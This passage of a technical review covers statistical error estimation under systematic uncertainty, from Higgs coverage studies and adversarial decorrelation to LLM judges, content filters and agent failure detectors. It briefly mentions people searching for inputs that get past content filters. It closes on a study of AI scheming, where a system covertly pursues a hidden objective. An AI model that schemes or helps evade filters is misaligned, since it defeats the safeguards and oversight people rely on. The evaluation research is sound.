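The organisers released the dataset publicly in May 2025, and He, Krause and Wang (2025) used it to test another method in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties*. They used a graph neural network, which represents the particles in a collision as connected points. They trained it on many random distortions so that its scores would change little between them, then fitted the binned scores and profiled the nuisance parameters.

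In the first of two parts of their coverage study, they ran 1,000 pseudo-experiments at each of nine signal strengths from 0.3 to 2.7, drawing new distortions each time. Coverage was between 66.2% and 68.3% at every signal strength, so it was good at each one, not only on average. The mean interval width was 0.557 at μ = 0.3, 0.71 at 1.8 and 0.521 at 2.7. The intervals were narrower at both ends because the fit considered only values from 0 to 3.

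In the second part, He and colleagues drew μ at random for 50,000 pseudo-experiments and found an average coverage of 66.97%. They describe the agreement with the target as excellent and the fluctuations as consistent with sampling noise. The agreement is good for practical purposes, but if the pseudo-experiments are independent, the standard error is 0.2 points and the average is about six standard errors too low. No single group of 1,000 pseudo-experiments was large enough to establish such a small fault. Each pseudo-experiment takes about five minutes on an ordinary processor, so 50,000 take about 174 days of computing time, though many can run in parallel.

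The average interval width was 0.634, compared with 0.460 for HEPHY and 0.497 for IBRAHIME, though He and colleagues caution that the test conditions were not identical. They attribute the wider intervals to training for robustness and suggest that binning may also have lost some information. Their comparison casts some doubt on the role of robustness training, because a version of the network trained only on undistorted events responded to the distortions in almost the same way. Comparing the final intervals from the two versions on the same pseudo-experiments would test this more directly.

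All these coverage figures depend on the simulator applying the same kinds of distortion that the analysis allows for. The organisers relax this condition in their next competition, which is about weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter in front of them. According to Bhimji and colleagues, the test data in the competition's second phase come from different physical models than the training data.

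## When the list of uncertainties is incomplete

Every interval so far depends on a list of conditions. The Higgs challenge tested intervals under the same six distortions that participants could model, which Benato and colleagues call "known unknowns". Suppose an unlisted infection raises the screening classifier's false positive rate in deployment from 5% to 6%, while the earlier estimate stays at 5%. A nominal 68% interval then contains the true share of sick people only about 4% of the time, as in the earlier coverage table. Pseudo-experiments that leave out the infection still show 68% coverage.

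### Training that shrinks only the estimate

An incomplete list does more damage when developers also use it to train the classifier. Ghosh and Nachman (2021) showed this in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* using adversarial training, which tries to make a classifier's score independent of a listed condition.

Their first example is how quarks and gluons turn into jets. Physicists cannot calculate this step from first principles, so their simulators use approximate models. Two common simulators, Pythia and Herwig, use different models, and analysts often treat the difference between their predictions as one standard deviation.

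Ghosh and Nachman trained a network on Pythia jets to separate W bosons from ordinary quark and gluon jets, using seven features such as the jet's mass. They trained another network on jets from both simulators, with an adversary trained to identify the simulator from the network's score. They then compared background rejection (one divided by the false positive rate) at a threshold that keeps 10% of the W bosons.

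The standard network's background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig, and the adversarial network's by about 20%. An analyst with only those two simulators would have concluded that adversarial training had halved the uncertainty. But Ghosh and Nachman also had a third simulator, Sherpa, which neither network had trained on, and the difference between Pythia and Sherpa was nearly the same for both networks. The adversarial network also rejected less background, so the training worsened performance and reduced only the estimate of the error.

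The same could happen with blood reagents. Suppose the screening classifier's false positive rate is 5% with reagent A, 7% with B and 8% with C. Adversarial training on A and B changes the rates to 6%, 6.5% and 9%. The difference between A and B, which the evaluator uses as the uncertainty, falls from 2 percentage points to 0.5. But a hospital that uses reagent C still has a false positive rate 3 points higher than one that uses A.

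Ghosh and Nachman's other example has a continuous nuisance parameter. Physicists calculate the rates of many processes as a series and stop after a few terms. The result then depends on an arbitrary quantity called the factorisation scale, which analysts halve and double to estimate the effect of the missing terms. Ghosh and Nachman stopped at the lowest order so they could check this estimate against the next order. Their networks used 12 features to separate events containing a single top quark from events containing a W boson and jets.

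At a threshold that keeps 10% of the top-quark events, the standard network's rejection was about 75. It was about 15% lower when the top-quark events came from the more accurate calculation. Adversarial training at least halved the effect of changing the scale, but it also roughly halved the rejection. The difference between the two calculations stayed about the same or grew.

Sherpa is also only a model, and the next-order calculation still leaves out terms, so neither comparison measures the real error. But each shows a difference that the usual estimate would have missed after adversarial training. Ghosh and Nachman add that training on the third sample as well would not solve the problem, because training would always leave out some other variation. They advise against training away theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of nuisance parameters, and they extend the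 warning to inference-aware training. They do not object when an uncertainty consists of known components, each with a clear statistical meaning.

### Corruptions left out of training

Image classifiers have a similar problem. Developers often train them on altered copies of images and then test them on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of 15 synthetic corruptions. They usually leave those corruptions out of training, but the alterations they do use may still resemble them. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) note that overlaying shifted copies of an image looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays did better on motion blur even though they had never trained on it.

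The researchers therefore created 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, as measured by their effect on a network's internal features. They set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. They fixed the selection before testing any special training method. The table shows error rates for some of the methods.

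| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C, in points | Improvement on new corruptions, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost seven eighths of its improvement, while AugMix, which combines many simple alterations, kept more than half. The two performed equally well on ImageNet-C, so results on that benchmark alone would not have shown this difference. Five other robust models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent rise in error, which is evidence that the new corruptions were not simply harder.

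The results also depend on which corruptions are held out. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images.

A held-out corruption can also lose its value over time. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web image collections already contain blur, noise and compression. They created six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding an image from small pictures of other things. The accuracies of nine models trained on web images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on these distortions, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. But the researchers adjusted the strongest distortions until either people or a standard model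 did no better than chance, so some of the difficulty was deliberate. Hospital images are also unlikely to contain such distortions, so it would be hard to turn a low score on them into an uncertainty for a medical classifier.

What a classifier learns from some types of error sometimes helps it detect others. *PAIR* (2026) describes a model that scores the work of AI agents, part of which learns from transcripts containing four types of error. Leaving one type out of training lowered the AUC on that type by at most 0.025, and leaving out two lowered it by at most 0.032. One held-out type had only ten negative examples, so its result is imprecise. *PAIR* attributes the small losses to patterns that the four types share, and a type without those patterns could be harder to detect.

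### Holding out a source of variation

An evaluator can test a list of uncertainties in the same way. The developers set aside one hospital, reagent or simulator and do not use it for training, choosing features or setting ranges. The evaluator then checks whether the final interval allows for the result under the held-out condition.

Suppose the evaluator holds out the hospital with the highest false positive rate, 6.4%, from the five past hospitals in the earlier example. The other four have a mean of 4.9% and a standard deviation of 0.55 points, so a 95% range from a bell curve runs from 3.8% to 6.0% and misses the held-out rate. When the evaluator holds out each of the other four in turn, the range from the remaining hospitals includes the held-out rate. One miss in five is weak evidence that the ranges are too narrow, and the evaluator would not have seen it by fitting all five hospitals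 together.

Holding out a hospital removes its data from training, which is a real loss when there are only five. Once developers change the classifier in response to the result, they also need a new hospital for the next test. Testing on a hospital that differs from the others in familiar ways gives no information about a condition that is new to all of them.

### Treating the size of an error as uncertain

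The range missed the fifth hospital partly because it treated 0.55 points as the exact standard deviation, although four values give only a rough estimate of one. *Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) includes this uncertainty in the likelihood. The analyst states a systematic error s and a relative uncertainty r in s, called the "error on the error". The model treats s² as an estimate of the true variance and gives that estimate a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers.

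Let d be the distance between a nuisance parameter and its earlier estimate. The usual constraint adds d²/s² to −2 ln L. If the analyst also profiles the unknown variance, the addition becomes

(1 + 1/(2r²)) ln(1 + 2r²d²/s²).

A distance of three standard errors adds a penalty of 9 under the usual constraint but only 5.1 if r is 0.5. The fitted value can therefore move further from an earlier estimate that conflicts with the data. In the example where the control sample gave 6.5% and the studies gave 5.0%, using r = 0.5 for the studies would raise the combined false positive rate from 5.7% to 5.9%.

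This constraint has the shape of Student's t distribution with 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. A standard deviation estimated from n values has n − 1 degrees of freedom, so r is about 1/√(2(n − 1)).

| Relative uncertainty r | Equivalent number of past values | Standard errors on each side of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited | 1.96 |
| 0.2 | 13 or 14 | 2.17 |
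| 0.41 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 0.71 | 2 | 12.7 |

With four hospitals, the range widens to 4.9 ± 1.7 points, or 3.2% to 6.6%, which includes the fifth hospital. The last row shows that two simulators provide little information about the size of an error, even if they were a random sample of all possible models. *Correlated Systematic Uncertainties and Errors-on-Errors in Measurement Combinations* (2024) notes that the meaning of one standard deviation is often ambiguous for theoretical uncertainties and two-point comparisons. It extends the model to errors that several measurements share and applies it to the mass of the top quark. *Effect of Systematic Uncertainty Estimation on the Muon g-2 Anomaly* (2021) applies the model to a disagreement between the measured and predicted magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The error on the theoretical prediction is itself uncertain.

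The model has drawbacks besides wider intervals. The usual large-sample formulas become unreliable when r exceeds about 0.2, according to *Higher-order asymptotic corrections and their application to the Gamma Variance Model* (2023), so the evaluator needs corrected formulas or pseudo-experiments. When there are no past values to count, r comes from the judgement of the experts who assigned the original error. The model also doesn't help with a missing condition, because there is no stated error to enlarge.

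### The worst case within a given distance

An evaluator can avoid listing conditions altogether by asking how bad the error could be under any distribution close to the test distribution. One measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x, y) ln( q(x, y)/p(x, y) ),

where the sum runs over all inputs and labels. It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit.

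Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% in the test and the evaluator allows any deployment distribution with a divergence of at most 0.1. Sorting all cases into just two groups, right and wrong answers, cannot increase the divergence. The deployment error e must therefore satisfy

e ln(e/0.05) + (1 − e) ln((1 − e)/0.95) ≤ 0.1.

The largest solution is 17.3%. A real distribution reaches this limit if every kind of case that the classifier gets wrong becomes 3.5 times as common and every other kind becomes 0.87 times as common. The limit depends strongly on the permitted divergence, or radius.

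| Radius | Worst error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.2% |
| 0.1 | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% |

The result also depends on the direction in which one measures. Limiting D(p‖q) to 0.1 instead of D(q‖p) gives a worst case of 20.6%.

### Justifying the radius

The evaluator can't use sampling theory to show that deployment will stay within a divergence of 0.1, but could start by calculating the divergence for familiar changes. Raising every score by 0.1 standard deviations, as the new reagent might, gives a divergence of 0.005 if the scores follow a bell curve. Increasing the share of people with another chronic illness from 20% to 30% gives 0.028. Reducing the share of sick people from 10% to 1% gives 0.071.

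A shift can have a substantial divergence without doing harm. The reduction in disease lowered the screening classifier's error from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the worst-case error for a divergence of 0.071 is about 16%. Small changes also add up. If 20 independent blood readings each shift by 0.1 standard deviations, the total divergence is 0.1, even if the classifier ignores all of them. If deployment contains any kind of case that was impossible in the test, the divergence is infinite. Calculating the divergence from only the classifier's score and the true label leaves out changes that cannot affect the error, and the bound still holds.

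The evaluator might also measure the divergence between past hospitals and use the largest value as the radius. This again assumes that the next hospital will resemble the earlier ones, and the measurement requires labels. The total divergence is the divergence between the inputs plus the average divergence between the labels given the same input. With unlabelled data, the evaluator can measure only the first part, which can show that a radius is too small but cannot confirm that it is large enough.

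Another approach is to choose the largest acceptable error and report the radius at which the worst case reaches it. For a test error of 5% and a limit of 10%, that radius is 0.021. This is smaller than the divergence for the change in chronic illness, so the general bound can't rule out an error above 10% even for a change of that size. Readers can check this comparison, but a radius of 0.1 chosen without a reason makes the worst case look better justified than it is.

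Extra assumptions can make the bound more useful. For example, if only the mix of patient groups changes, the overall error at any radius can't exceed the worst group's error rate, which is 13.5% in the screening test data. The worst case over all distributions is better for deciding how much safety margin to require than for estimating what will probably happen.

### Goodness of fit

The data may also show directly that the list is incomplete. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the observed data are plausible under the best-fitting values of the listed parameters. A pull can indicate a conflict about one of those parameters, but a missing condition may cause a mismatch that adjusting them cannot remove.

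Suppose the evaluator fits the screening scores in 20 bins and 18 degrees of freedom remain. If the model is right, chi-squared, which measures the total mismatch, averages 18 and exceeds 28.9 only 5% of the time. A condition missing from the list that shifts one bin by three standard deviations raises the average to 27, so a test that rejects the model above 28.9 would miss it more than half the time. A test designed for that bin would detect it much more often, but the evaluator would have to know which bin to test.

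Some omissions produce no mismatch. If an unlisted infection gives 100 healthy people in 10,000 the same distribution of scores as sick people, the fit matches every bin but estimates that 2% of people are sick when only 1% are. Only labels or another feature could reveal the mistake. Even when a test finds a mismatch, it doesn't give the evaluator a corrected interval.

### The New Physics Learning Machine

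The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) uses a flexible model, such as a neural network, to search for a mismatch without binning the data. Physicists developed it to look for new particles without specifying what they would look like. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) reviews how NPLM works and how far users can trust it.

1. Simulate a large reference sample under the known conditions.
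2. Train a model f(x) to distinguish the observed data from the reference sample. It estimates the logarithm of the observed density of cases at x divided by the expected density.
3. Calculate the test statistic

t = 2[ Σ f(x) over the observed cases − (N/m) Σ (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference cases ],

where N is the expected number of observed cases and m is the size of the reference sample.

4. Repeat the training and calculation on pseudo-experiments without any anomaly, to learn how large t becomes by chance.

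Suppose the reference predicts 1,000 cases in some region and the data contain 1,100. If f is ln 1.1 there and zero elsewhere, t is 2(1,100 × 0.0953 − 1,000 × 0.1) = 9.7. In a test designed in advance to count cases in that region, this would be a difference of 3.1 standard deviations. But a network with 45 adjustable weights also fits chance fluctuations, which increases t. If t follows a chi-squared distribution with 45 degrees of freedom when the reference is correct, it averages 45 with a standard deviation of 9.5. The excess in this region would add about 9.7 to t, which is only about one standard deviation.

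NPLM can also include the listed nuisance parameters. The analyst trains networks to learn how each parameter changes the reference density, then profiles the parameters with and without f. The test statistic measures how much f improves the fit beyond what the listed parameters can explain. According to Amram and colleagues, NPLM is the only method of its type that currently handles systematic uncertainties in this way.

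No test can be sensitive to every possible difference, and the choice of model affects which ones NPLM finds. Narrow bell curves make it more sensitive to sharp peaks, for example, and broad ones make it more sensitive to wide excesses. Combining tests with different widths makes the sensitivity more even. The chi-squared approximation has only empirical support, so analysts calculate significance from pseudo-experiments. They must also check that the distribution of t stays the same when the nuisance parameters change. The method currently works best with few features, and researchers are still working to use it in analyses of real collision data.

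Developers of such searches may tune them on the same example signals that they later use to report sensitivity. In their review, Amram and colleagues suggest holding out data here too, by testing the finished method on signals that nobody used during development. Ideally, an outside party would choose these signals and hide them from the analysts.

In *Covariant Contrastive Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Anomaly Detection*, Tong, Harris and Grosso (2026) compressed 57 features of simulated collisions into four numbers and applied NPLM to those. When the list of uncertainties omitted the jet energy scale, an ordinary condition, a 2.5% change in it moved the test statistic in the same direction as a new particle would. Adding the energy scale as a nuisance parameter did not fully correct this, because the compression had made the effect of the shift too complicated for the simple model they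 used. They then trained the compression so that the logarithm of the density changed in proportion to the energy shift. After this training, 400 pseudo-experiments at each shifted energy scale agreed with those at the nominal scale.

The correction moderately reduced sensitivity in a comparison that did not include uncertainties. The final method was much better at finding some signals than others. When Tong and colleagues added 100 signal events to a sample of about 10,000, two of the four signal types typically reached at least 2.8 standard deviations, the largest value they could measure with 400 pseudo-experiments. The other two typically reached only about 1.0 and 0.6.

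A physicist looking for new particles would regard a detection caused by an unlisted calibration error as a false alarm, but someone evaluating a classifier would want to find that error. The health authority could use NPLM to compare the features of people in deployment with a reference sample that allows for the listed changes in disease frequency, illness and reagent. A large t would justify examining the people with the highest values of f. A small t would be weaker evidence, because an unlisted group making up 1% of the population could go unnoticed. Like other tests that use only inputs, NPLM would also miss a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

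## Measuring error when a language model is the classifier

A language model accepts any text as input, and its user describes the classes in words. More conditions could therefore change than with a blood test, including the instruction itself. The table gives three common uses.

| Use | Question for the model | What may shift |
|---|---|---|
| Judge of another model's answers | Is this answer correct? | Topic, the model being judged, wording of the judge's instruction, share of correct answers |
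| Filter for harmful content | Is this request harmful? | Topic, language, people's phrasing, share of harmful requests |
| Detector of failures in agent transcripts | Did this run fail, and at which step? | Kind of task, the agent, the way failures arise, share of failed runs |

A change in only the share of correct answers, harmful requests or failed runs is a label shift, so the earlier arithmetic applies. For example, a detector that flags 80% of failed runs and 5% of successful ones has a precision of 94% if half the runs fail, but 25% if only 2% do. The other changes in the table can alter the error rates.

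A content filter's accuracy can depend heavily on the subject of the text. The toxic-comment classifier in WILDS, for example, did far worse on comments about one demographic group than on average. People trying to get past a filter also create a shift deliberately by searching for inputs that it misclassifies, so its error rate on their inputs can exceed its estimated average.

### Correcting a judge's score

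Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge's score overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones, so a true difference of 40 points appears as 24.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, remove this bias with the same error-rate correction used earlier to estimate the share of sick people from the share flagged. Their confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the judge's score and its error rates, which they estimate from human labels. In simulations with this judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy they tried. For most of those accuracies, intervals based on the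 raw score almost never contained the true value.

The method was also tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could distinguish only models with very different win rates.

The human labels might be more useful without the judge. In the simulated example, when true accuracy is 50%, the corrected score has a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 3.5 points for grading 200 random answers by hand. If a judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, then even with unlimited judged answers it must be at least 85% accurate to do better than the labels alone when half the answers are right, and at least 89% accurate when 80% are right. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot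 Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Prediction-powered inference can give a poor judge less weight. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive conditions under which it has strictly smaller variance than the error-rate correction. But if the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the rest, only the error-rate correction still works, and only if the judge's error rates are the same in both.

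### When the judged model changes

A judge's error rates may depend on which model's answers it grades. Suppose models A and B are both right 70% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers from either model, but 30% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes are more fluent. The raw scores are 72% for A and 75% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 70% and 75%. The correction widens B's false lead from 3 points to 5 because it divides the gap between the raw scores by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0.6 for A.

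*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from the incorrect ones. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

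| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference ranked the right model higher, but its interval narrowly excluded the true difference.

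Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge discriminates equally well between right and wrong answers from each model. This check would have revealed the biology problem, but the shared correction can be wrong even when the judge passes. On mathematics questions, the difference in discrimination between the two models was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. An evaluator should therefore give each model its own error rates as nuisance parameters and collect human labels for each model.

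*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends publishing how often a judge accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. These rates show whether the judge tends to be too lenient or too strict. The paper also recommends clustering the rates' intervals by question, which means treating all the answers to one question as a group, because the judge's errors on them may be related.

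### Changing the wording

An evaluator can test how much an instruction's wording affects the judge's verdicts by giving it the same answers under two equivalent wordings. Some verdicts may also change between runs with the same wording, so *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for this purpose, compares agreement between wordings with agreement between repeated runs. If repeated runs agree on 95% of answers and the two wordings agree on 88%, the wording accounts for 7 percentage points of disagreement.

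Stability alone is a poor measure of quality, because a judge that accepts every answer is perfectly stable. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore tested seven judges on two kinds of edit. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of edits that should not have affected it, so a test using only such edits would have made all seven look reliable. But they detected only 31.9% of edits that should have affected the verdict. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1%.

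### Recalibrating a judge for another domain

Some judges give a probability that an answer is correct, and developers often recalibrate these probabilities on labelled answers. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a recalibration from one domain works in another. The eight domains included mathematics, code, summarization and factual questions, with 40 answers in each. Two small language models wrote the answers, and thirteen judges, most of them small open models, graded them.

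For each judge and ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted the recalibration on 24 answers from the source domain and tested it on 24 from the target domain. The other 16 target answers provided labels for comparison methods. The researchers repeated part of the study with the second answer-writing model, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

They compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds and so can raise or lower all the probabilities. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which recalibration worsened the Brier score.

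| Recalibration | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source labels | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, source labels | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from all other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

For a fifth of the source domains, the probabilities from Platt scaling barely depended on the judge's score. Every answer got a probability close to the source domain's share of correct answers, which could be far from the target domain's share.

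Sixteen target labels gave the best result, but the probabilities were still poor. Afrin and Shihab count the squared error for one class, so their Brier score is half the one defined earlier, and a judge that always assigns 50% scores 0.25. The original probabilities averaged 0.414, and the best method in the table reduced this to 0.243. A high temperature moves every probability towards 50%, so much of the improvement may have come from discarding the judges' confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge, started at 0.232, and Platt scaling with 16 target labels lowered this by 0.052, though this result covers only one judge and 56 transfers.

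### Why an accuracy gap does not certify a transfer

Similar shares of correct answers in two domains do not reliably indicate that recalibration is safe to reuse between them. Afrin and Shihab call the difference between these shares the accuracy gap. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second answer-writing model, the correlation was 0.09. Afrin and Shihab computed the gap and the outcome from separate sets of labels because using the same labels for both would have raised the first correlation to 0.44.

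They also prove that the accuracy gap does not determine the calibration error in the target domain. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 0.25 probability of being right and the other half 0.75. These probabilities are correct in the source domain and in one target domain. In a second target domain, the answers given 0.25 are right 75% of the time and those given 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are right in each domain, so the accuracy gap is zero for both targets, but the average calibration error is zero in the first target and 50 points in the second.

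A large gap between the share of correct answers and the average probability can still reveal a calibration failure, because the average calibration error is at least as large as that gap. If the average probability is 80% in both domains but the share of correct answers falls from 80% in the first to 60% in the second, the average calibration error in the second is at least 20 points. Afrin and Shihab turned this bound into a statistical test that allows for sampling error. With 1,024 labels from each domain, the test detected only 13% of the transfers whose calibration error exceeded 10 points.

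Importance weighting could not fix the transfers either. A domain classifier typically separated the source and target questions perfectly, so there was no overlap on which to base the weights.

### Injected and natural failures

Finding the step in an agent transcript where the run went wrong takes a person a long time, so benchmark builders often inject an error at a known step and use that step as the label. A classifier may then score well by recognising that an error was injected.

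Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested methods for finding the faulty turn in a transcript on AFTraj, a benchmark with 108 injected and 55 natural failures. Each method read the transcript one turn at a time and had to raise its first alarm at the faulty turn. One method was a simple classifier that used only weighted word counts from the current turn. Another was a probe, a linear classifier that takes the activations of a language model, Qwen3-8B, as input. The researchers trained both on transcripts of other tasks, and prompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro without training them.

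The share of injected failures, w, can be treated as a nuisance parameter. The word-count classifier found 65.7% of injected failures and 20.0% of natural ones, compared with 48.1% and 54.5% for GPT-4.1. The two have the same overall accuracy when

65.7w + 20.0(1 − w) = 48.1w + 54.5(1 − w),

which gives w = 34.5/52.1, or about 66%. Other shares give the following accuracies.

| Share injected | Word counts | GPT-4.1 | Probe | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
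|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% | 54.5% | 30.9% | 54.5% |
| 25% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 59.2% |
| 66.3% (released test) | 50.3% | 50.3% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| 100% | 65.7% | 48.1% | 77.8% | 63.9% |

The released test happens to sit at the crossing point, so the word-count classifier and GPT-4.1 tie at 82 correct out of 163. Both were right on only 36 of the failures. The intervals that Xu and Gao report for the two differences in accuracy put the crossing point very roughly between 45% and 87%. The probe overtakes DeepSeek V4 Pro at 63.0%, with an interval from 38.1% to 92.0%.

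Nobody injects errors in ordinary use, so the top row is the most relevant if the benchmark's natural failures resemble those in deployment. GPT-4.1 leads that row by 34.5 points (interval 15.4 to 52.0), so it is the better choice even though the headline scores are equal.

Part of the difference may come from the type of task. Every coding failure in the test was injected, while most failures in the agentic tasks were natural. On the agentic tasks alone, the word-count classifier's advantage on injected failures shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the interval included zero. A separate experiment on 468 agentic failures compared words with structural clues, such as a turn's position and length. Words scored higher than structural clues on injected failures (64.2% against 44.6%) but lower on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%). This suggests that injection leaves recognisable wording even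 within one type of task.

These accuracies also leave out the 169 successful runs in the test. A developer choosing a detector would need its false alarm rate on such runs, because most runs in deployment may be successful.

The choice of metric can also hide that a detector is useless. On Aegis, a benchmark that asks which agents in a group were at fault, a detector that blamed every agent scored 49.2% on a common measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When Xu and Gao required exactly the right set of agents, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

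### Training on constructed examples

Training a probe on constructed failures can leave it worse at finding natural ones. This probe found 77.8% of injected failures but only 30.9% of natural ones. Qwen3-8B, the model whose internal numbers the probe reads, found 58.2% of the natural failures when the researchers asked it directly. The probe's training data contained 421 injected failures and 217 natural ones, so it had more examples of injection to learn from.

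In another experiment, Xu and Gao found that the injection method revealed which step was faulty. In 311 runs of a text-game agent called ALFAgent, the method left no written reasoning after the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with reasoning, regardless of its content, was right in 310 runs. GPT-4.1 was right in 58.8% of the runs.

The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models on these labels, and both reached at least 99.7% accuracy on runs they had not trained on. Adding plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error itself, lowered their accuracy by 31 to 99 points. The same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, by 4 and 9 points. A held-out set made with the same injection method would not have revealed the fine-tuned models' drop in accuracy.

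Filters for harmful content could fail in the same way if developers train them on requests that another language model wrote to order, because the filter may learn that model's style along with the harmful subject. Xu and Gao's figures concern failed runs, so they don't measure how large this effect would be in a filter. An evaluator can measure it by collecting natural harmful requests, keeping them out of training, and reporting accuracy on them separately. The evaluator should do the same with harmless requests on similar topics, because a filter that recognises only the constructed style may also raise fewer false alarms than one that recognises the subject.

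### Errors that judges share

Using more tests does not remove a judge's bias if every test uses the same judge. Suppose a company averages a model's scores on 25 tests. The judge's bias towards this model has a standard deviation of 4 points, and each test adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the average is √(4² + 2²/25) = 4.02 points. An analyst who treated all the errors as independent would report √(4² + 2²)/√25 = 0.89 points.

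A panel of different judges helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs with 100 human labels each. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

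All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. On a second set of sentences, the panel was 6.5 points worse than the best judge.

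Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so errors may be more frequent than on clearer questions. An evaluator without human labels also can't know which judge is best, and using a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad one. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a more favourable result for panels in labelling e-commerce data. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still did better than every member.

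Using judges from different model families reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more information than a new prompt. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Human labels are still necessary because agreement between judges can't show whether they are all correct or all making the same mistake.

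### Combining evidence about alignment

The same problem arises when developers combine many studies into one judgement about safety. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether their successors are safe. They are concerned with scheming, in which a system covertly pursues a hidden objective, and argue that the plan could produce a badly overconfident assessment even if the agents doing the research are honest.

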